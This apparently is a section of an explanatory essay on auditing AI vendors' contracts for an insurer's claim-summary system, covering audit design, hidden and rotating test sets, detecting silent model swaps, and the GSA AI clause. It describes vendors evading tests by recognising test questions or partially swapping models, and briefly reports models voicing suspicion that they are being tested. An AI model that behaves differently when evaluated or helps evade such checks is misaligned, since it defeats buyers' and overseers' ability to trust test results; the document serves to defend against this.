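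All of these rules also depend on the grades. Saig and colleagues show that a buyer can compensate for a grader's random mistakes by putting more money at stake. But if the vendor can influence the grader, higher stakes make the problem worse. At $2,000 an error, a vendor that persuades the grader to drop five errors a month gains $10,000, as much as it would gain by cutting its true error rate by one percentage point. Persuading the grader probably also costs less than improving the system. Until someone independent does the grading, the insurer shouldn't attach large sums to a score, and a small credit and an easy exit are safer.

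Many buyers can't negotiate any of this because large AI companies offer only their standard terms. These buyers can still split their work between two vendors, grade a sample from each, and move some work every quarter to whichever does better. If the insurer moves a fifth of its claims, $20,000 a month in fees shifts from one vendor to the other, though neither agreed to a penalty.

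## How should the tolerance be audited when tests leak and models change?

Under the sliding scale, each error in the insurer's monthly sample of 500 summaries moves $2,000 from one side to the other, so both sides care who runs the test and who keeps the records. The insurer also has to know whether it is still using the system it tested last month.

### Four ways to run the audit

| Arrangement | Who holds the data | Who pays | What can go wrong |
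|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor reports | The vendor | The vendor | Lenient grading, edited records, excluded cases |
| Buyer tests | The buyer | The buyer | Overcounted errors, unusually hard cases |
| Independent auditor | The auditor, with copies from both sides | Both, or whoever the contract names | Favouring the side that does the hiring |
| Joint panel | A shared store that neither side can edit | Both | Delay, and bargaining over errors |

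Vendor reports cost the least because the vendor already stores the outputs, but they are the easiest to distort. In Cornwall, Serco's staff altered some of the raw data. The insurer can prevent this cheaply by saving its own copy of every summary as it arrives, with the time and the model version.

When the insurer does the testing, it is tempted to count too many errors instead. If its staff mark 15 errors where there are only ten, the vendor loses an extra $10,000. This can happen without anyone lying, because a grader who knows that doubtful cases earn the company money will probably call more of them errors. The vendor can protect itself with a right to send the 15 marked summaries to an outside grader, mixed with 45 that the insurer passed and with all the marks removed. That takes about ten hours. The vendor can also ask whether the insurer's staff corrected the summaries they marked,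 because an insurer that claims money for an error but leaves it in the claim file may not really think it is an error.

An independent auditor has no direct stake in the score but would like to be hired again, so it has a reason to be lenient if the vendor chooses the auditor every year and harsh if the insurer does. The European Commission's model clauses add a small bias, because the public body normally does not have to pay the supplier's audit costs if the auditor finds a failure. The parties can avoid most of the bias by drawing the auditor by lot from an agreed list and splitting a fixed fee. The auditor will also need access to claim files, which contain medical records, so the contract has to permit this access from the start.

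A joint panel might have one member from each side and a neutral chair. It suits disputes about how to interpret the definition of an error, but it works badly if the chair tends to split the difference. Suppose the vendor honestly reports the true count of ten errors and the insurer claims 16. A chair who settles on 13 gives the insurer $6,000 for exaggerating, and next month the vendor will probably claim only four. The chair should instead decide each disputed summary separately, without knowing who marked it.

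The insurer can combine these options. Its own staff can grade the monthly sample, an outside grader can recheck a mixed batch, and an independent auditor can investigate the whole process less often.

### How often to audit

Suppose the vendor could save $30,000 a month by quietly cutting quality. An audit of that month would detect the cut 60% of the time, and the penalty is $200,000. If the insurer audits each month with probability p, the vendor's expected penalty for cheating is p × 0.60 × $200,000, which exceeds the $30,000 saved only if p is above 25%.

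| Penalty | Chance that an audit detects cheating | Audit probability must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 90% | 17% |
| $200,000 | 60% | 25% |
| $100,000 | 60% | 50% |
| $50,000 | 60% | 100% |

The last row is impossible, so with a penalty of $50,000 or less, even monthly audits wouldn't deter this vendor. A liability cap can therefore prevent audits from working as a deterrent, although they would still give the insurer information.

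Audits can also wrongly find that an honest vendor cheated. If this happens in one in 20 audits, the required probability rises to about 27%, because honest vendors are sometimes penalized too. An honest vendor would then lose about $2,700 a month on average to false accusations and would presumably add that to its price. Testing a second, larger sample before applying any penalty would reduce this cost.

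Audit dates have to be unpredictable. Auditing every fourth month on a known date gives a 25% audit rate, but the vendor could cheat in the other three months and save $90,000. If the insurer never audits two months in a row, the vendor could also cheat safely in the month after an audit. Deciding by random draw each month whether to audit avoids both problems. Sampling stored outputs from earlier months also helps, though the evidence will be weaker if the vendor cheated in only one of the four months.

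### When announcing the test works better

Keeping a test secret isn't always better than announcing it. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares school tests with police enforcing a speed limit. If the police announce where they will be, drivers slow down only there. If the police keep their positions secret, drivers may slow down everywhere, or not at all if the police are few and the fine is small.

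The same reasoning applies to the insurer. Suppose it receives ten kinds of claim, tests two kinds each quarter, and charges the vendor $50,000 for each tested kind that falls short. If the insurer keeps its choice secret, each kind has a one-in-five chance of being tested, so neglecting one costs the vendor $10,000 a quarter on average.

| Vendor's quarterly cost of keeping one kind up to standard | Kinds kept up if the insurer announces its choice | Kinds kept up if the choice is secret |
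|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | 2 | 10 |
| $20,000 | 2 | 0 |
| $60,000 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping the test secret works much better than announcing it when good work is cheap for the vendor. When good work costs more than the average penalty, the vendor would rather skip it everywhere and risk being penalized. Announcing the test at least gets two kinds of work done properly. Lazear similarly concludes that a school should tell pupils who find learning difficult exactly what the test requires.

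The insurer could also make secrecy work at $20,000 by testing five kinds a quarter, which raises the average penalty to $25,000. If it can't afford that, it should announce tests for the expensive kinds it most needs, such as handwritten injury claims, and keep the rest secret.

### Keeping the payment formula secret

A buyer can hide how much each part of the score will count, as well as which cases it will check. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study everything if they couldn't predict the exam. In their model, adapted from Holmstrom and Milgrom's, an *agent* (here the vendor) has two tasks, and only the agent knows which is easier.

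In a simplified version, the vendor has ten weeks of engineering to divide between typed and handwritten claims. Each week yields one point of improvement, or 1.1 points on the kind the vendor is better at, but the insurer doesn't know which kind that is. If the insurer pays $10,000 a point for both, the vendor spends all ten weeks on its better kind. So the insurer promises to pay $18,000 a point for one kind and $2,000 for the other, and to toss a coin at the end of the quarter to decide which kind gets the higher rate.

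| | The better kind pays $18,000 | The better kind pays $2,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten weeks on the better kind | $198,000 | $22,000 | $110,000 |
| Five weeks on each | $109,000 | $101,000 | $105,000 |

A vendor that dislikes risk will give up $5,000 on average to avoid the gamble, so it splits its time equally. If it were twice as good at one kind, an equal split would cost it $50,000 on average, and it might well gamble instead.

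Ederer and colleagues prove that some published formula does better than a random one in any of these situations:

- The vendor has no private knowledge of which task is easier for it.
- The vendor doesn't dislike risk enough to work on both tasks.
- The buyer gains too little from balanced work.

They also find situations in which the random formula beats every published formula of the kind they study. In one, the vendor finds one task only slightly easier than the other. In another, the vendor strongly dislikes risk and the scores contain little noise. In a third, averaging the two scores would cancel out little noise, because the noise is small or affects both scores alike. Lopsided weights lose the benefit of averaging, so the vendor bears more risk and wants to be paid for it.

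The gamble in the table would matter little to a large AI company with thousands of customers, so the coin toss would probably not change how it divides its engineers' time. A small vendor that depends on the insurer might change its allocation a lot, but it would also ask for a higher fee. Lazear's argument for secret tests doesn't require the vendor to dislike risk, which makes hidden cases more widely useful than hidden weights. If the insurer uses a coin toss, the vendor should be able to watch it. Otherwise the insurer could wait for the scores and choose whichever weights cost it less.

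### Public rules with unseen cases

The usual compromise is to tell the vendor the definition of an error, the grading instructions, the mix of claims, the acceptance rule and the penalties, but not which claims the graders will read. This keeps the vendor's financial risk low without letting it memorise the answers.

The compromise is weaker for rare kinds of claim. Handwritten injury claims make up 200 of the insurer's 10,000 a month, so a sample of 500 includes about ten. If the system gets 20% of handwritten injury claims wrong, the vendor loses about $4,000 a month. If better handwriting software costs $6,000 a month, the vendor won't buy it, even though it knows the rules and can't see the cases. The insurer can publish a rule that it will also test 100 of these claims every month and deduct $500 for each error in them. Without the software, the vendor would then lose a further $10,000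 a month. The extra grading takes about 17 hours.

Predictable topics also weaken a test. *“Teaching to the Test” in the NCLB Era*, a study of maths and reading tests in three US states, found that a few topics accounted for much of the score and that students did better on questions about them. This doesn't prove that teachers aimed at the test, since schools might have stressed those topics anyway. But it suggests that new questions aren't enough if people can predict their topics. The insurer could keep its list of topics broad and randomly choose which of the less common ones to test each quarter.

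Secrecy also requires the vendor to trust the insurer, which could fill a hidden test with impossible claims or replace some cases after seeing the results. To prevent this, the insurer can give a third party a sealed copy of the cases and answers before the test. The third party can check that the mix of claims matches the published rules, and after the test the vendor can inspect the cases behind any failure.

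### Why a test set wears out

Each time the insurer reuses a hidden test, the score may reveal some of the answers. Suppose the system that flags claims for investigators is tested on 1,000 old claims. A vendor that changes its answer to one claim and resubmits will see the score rise by 0.1 percentage points if the new answer is right and fall by the same amount if it is wrong. After enough submissions, the vendor will know every answer. Few vendors would do this deliberately, but an honest team that keeps whichever changes raise the score does something similar more slowly.

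Limiting feedback slows the leak. A vendor told only "pass" or "fail" once a quarter gets four yes-or-no answers a year, but it learns almost nothing about how to fix its system.

The insurer can get round this by rotating the hidden set. Suppose the set has 1,500 claims and the insurer replaces 500 of them each quarter, which takes about 83 hours at ten minutes per claim. It can then give the vendor the retired claims with the graders' comments as detailed feedback, because those claims no longer count. Rotation also helps to detect leaks. If the system makes five errors on the oldest 500 claims and 15 on the newest 500, and the two groups are equally difficult, a gap at least that large in favour of the older claims would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

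The *reusable holdout*, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015, limits more precisely what the vendor learns about the hidden test data. The vendor has a practice set, the insurer has a hidden set, and the insurer scores each new version of the system on both. If the scores differ by less than about one percentage point (the exact threshold varies slightly at random), the insurer reports only the practice score. If they differ by more, the insurer reports the hidden score with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed allowance. The vendor therefore learns little about the hidden set unless it has tuned the system too closely to the practice set.

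The method needs a large hidden set, because one percentage point is half of the insurer's 2% limit. It also protects only against leaks through scores. If the vendor runs the model on its own computers, every test gives the vendor the claims, and its staff can look at them afterwards even without the answers. The set is therefore fully hidden only for the first test, unless the insurer or a neutral party can run the system elsewhere.

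Live samples avoid this problem. If the insurer draws 500 claims only after the system has summarised the whole month's, the vendor can't treat those 500 differently, because nobody knew in advance which ones they would be. Another reason to prefer live samples is that some current models voice suspicion that they are being tested, as Help Net Security reported of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. The hidden set is still useful for testing a new version before it handles real claims.

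### Silent model swaps

A vendor can pass a test honestly and then secretly switch to a cheaper model, which *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls "model substitution". The earlier test results no longer describe the system the buyer is using.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for such changes. At signing, the insurer could run 25 old claims through the system ten times each and save the 250 answers. Later, it would run the same claims ten times each again. It would then compare pairs of answers to the same claim, position by position, and count the matches. If the model hasn't changed, new answers should resemble old ones about as much as the old ones resemble each other. To check whether a difference could be luck, a computer shuffles the old and new answers together many times and measures the difference after each shuffle.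 If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a difference as large as the real one, the test reports a change.

In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of changes, including *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run. The test was much weaker at detecting fp16, a mild form of quantization. A harder version of the test, which compares characters so that it can handle unrelated models, detected every complete swap except some within the Llama family, where it caught about three in four. A vendor's move to a smaller model from the same developer is therefore one of the harder changes for an insurer to detect.

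Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 each. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the models Meta had released. At a 5% false alarm rate, one or two of 31 unchanged services would fail by chance, so most of the 11 differences were probably real. Some were larger than the difference an entirely different model would have produced.

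*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide access to well-known models. One service's "GPT-5" gave answers distinguishable from the real GPT-5's on both a maths and a science benchmark. According to the study, passing the test doesn't certify that a service is supplying the right model, because the test covers only the answers it samples.

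*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* considers vendors that try to avoid detection by swapping models for only a random share of requests, or by recognising test questions and sending those to the real model. Partial swaps are especially hard to detect because the measure that Gao and colleagues use is a squared distance. If only 10% of requests go to another model, the measure falls to a hundredth of its full value, and the insurer would need roughly 100 times as many answers. If it pays the usual $10 a summary, the cost rises from $2,500 to $250,000, so the contract should provide some test runs free of charge.

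Researchers are working on these gaps. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests a method on 16 models. The method also estimates what share of requests went to a substitute. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) addresses a subtler way a provider could save money, by supplying less reasoning effort than the customer bought.

The insurer can't tell from any of this whether the summaries got worse. A harmless change of wording could set off the test, while a fault that affects one summary in 200 would probably go undetected. An honest vendor tested every month at the 5% level has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A positive result should therefore lead to a fresh graded sample and a request for an explanation, not a penalty.

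### Pinned versions and retesting

Pinning a version removes the need for many of these tests, if the vendor honours the pin. But a vendor that builds on another company's model can't keep a version after that company withdraws it. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) gives a recent example. On 30 September 2026 Anthropic told developers that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. A vendor that had promised its customers 90 days' notice, as in the Intellectual Property Owners Association's template, could not have given it. The vendor should promise only as much notice as its own supplier guarantees, or have a second model ready.

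A pinned model can also perform differently if the claims change. If hard claims rise from 10% to 15% of the total, and the system still gets 0.6% of easy claims and 15% of hard ones wrong, its error rate rises from 2.04% to 2.76%, although the vendor has changed nothing. The insurer can recalculate the error rate for the agreed mix of claims when it decides what the vendor owes. It should use the actual 2.76% to decide how far to rely on the summaries.

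The contract can list what requires a new test, much like the FDA's change control plans:

| Trigger | What the insurer does |
|---|---|
| A new model or version | Tests the old and new versions on the same claims before the switch |
| New instructions to the model, or new settings | Runs a small comparison first, then a full test if the answers differ much |
| Handwritten claims rise above 10% of the total | Draws an extra sample of handwritten claims |
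| A swap test reports a change | Grades a fresh live sample and asks the vendor to explain |

Comparing two versions of a system that sorts claims can take little grading. Suppose both versions process the month's 10,000 claims and give the same answer on 9,700. They make the same errors on those, so the insurer needs to grade only the other 300, which takes 25 hours at five minutes each. If the new version is right on 180 and the old one on 120, the new version made 60 fewer errors that month. This method doesn't give either version's total error rate, and it doesn't work for summaries, because two versions will word nearly all of them differently.

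### The US government's AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the US government's purchasing, now has contract terms on several of these points. Its AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, appears in memo RGO-2026-01 and took effect on 19 October 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it covers contracts for chatbots, AI agents and similar products that process government data, and it overrides conflicting vendor terms. GSA adopted the clause as a deviation from its existing rules, so formal rulemaking is still to come.

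The vendor must report a material change within seven calendar days of identifying it if the change degrades performance or truthfulness, weakens safeguards or materially increases bias. Zava explains that the notice must describe the change and its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it, and any negative effects found. A June draft had also required 30 days' notice before material changes such as swapping providers, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026). The seven-day notice can arrive after the government has used the worse system.

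Before replacing a model, the vendor must make "reasonable efforts" to let the government use the old and new versions side by side for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. If another company decides when the model is retired, the vendor only has to tell the government within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available. Even 15 days would be tight for the insurer, because grading 1,500 summaries takes 250 hours. About three people working full time could finish in that period, but only if they had the claims and grading instructions ready beforehand.

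The government may also run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it. This right is valuable because a vendor's demonstration might use a different model or settings. For AI agents, the clause also calls for a summary of the system's actions, including which model it sent each task to, as far as the system records them. This summary could help reveal a model swap, but the vendor produces it, so the government would still need its own tests.

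The buyer could abuse these testing powers. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the factors the government may assess, including truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and "other factors determined by the Government". The government may also suspend use of the system at any time. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says she doesn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means. A vendor can't prepare for a test if the buyer can invent the criteria afterwards. The insurer can copy the right to test the live system, but it should limit the tests that affect payment to the errors defined in the contract.

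The insurer should also change when the notice period starts. Under GSA's wording, a vendor reports only what it identifies, so one that rarely checks its own system will have little to report. Even a careful vendor may be slow to notice a problem, as Anthropic was when its programming tool got worse in spring 2026. The insurer could start the seven days when either side's test shows a decline, and require the vendor to run such a test every month.
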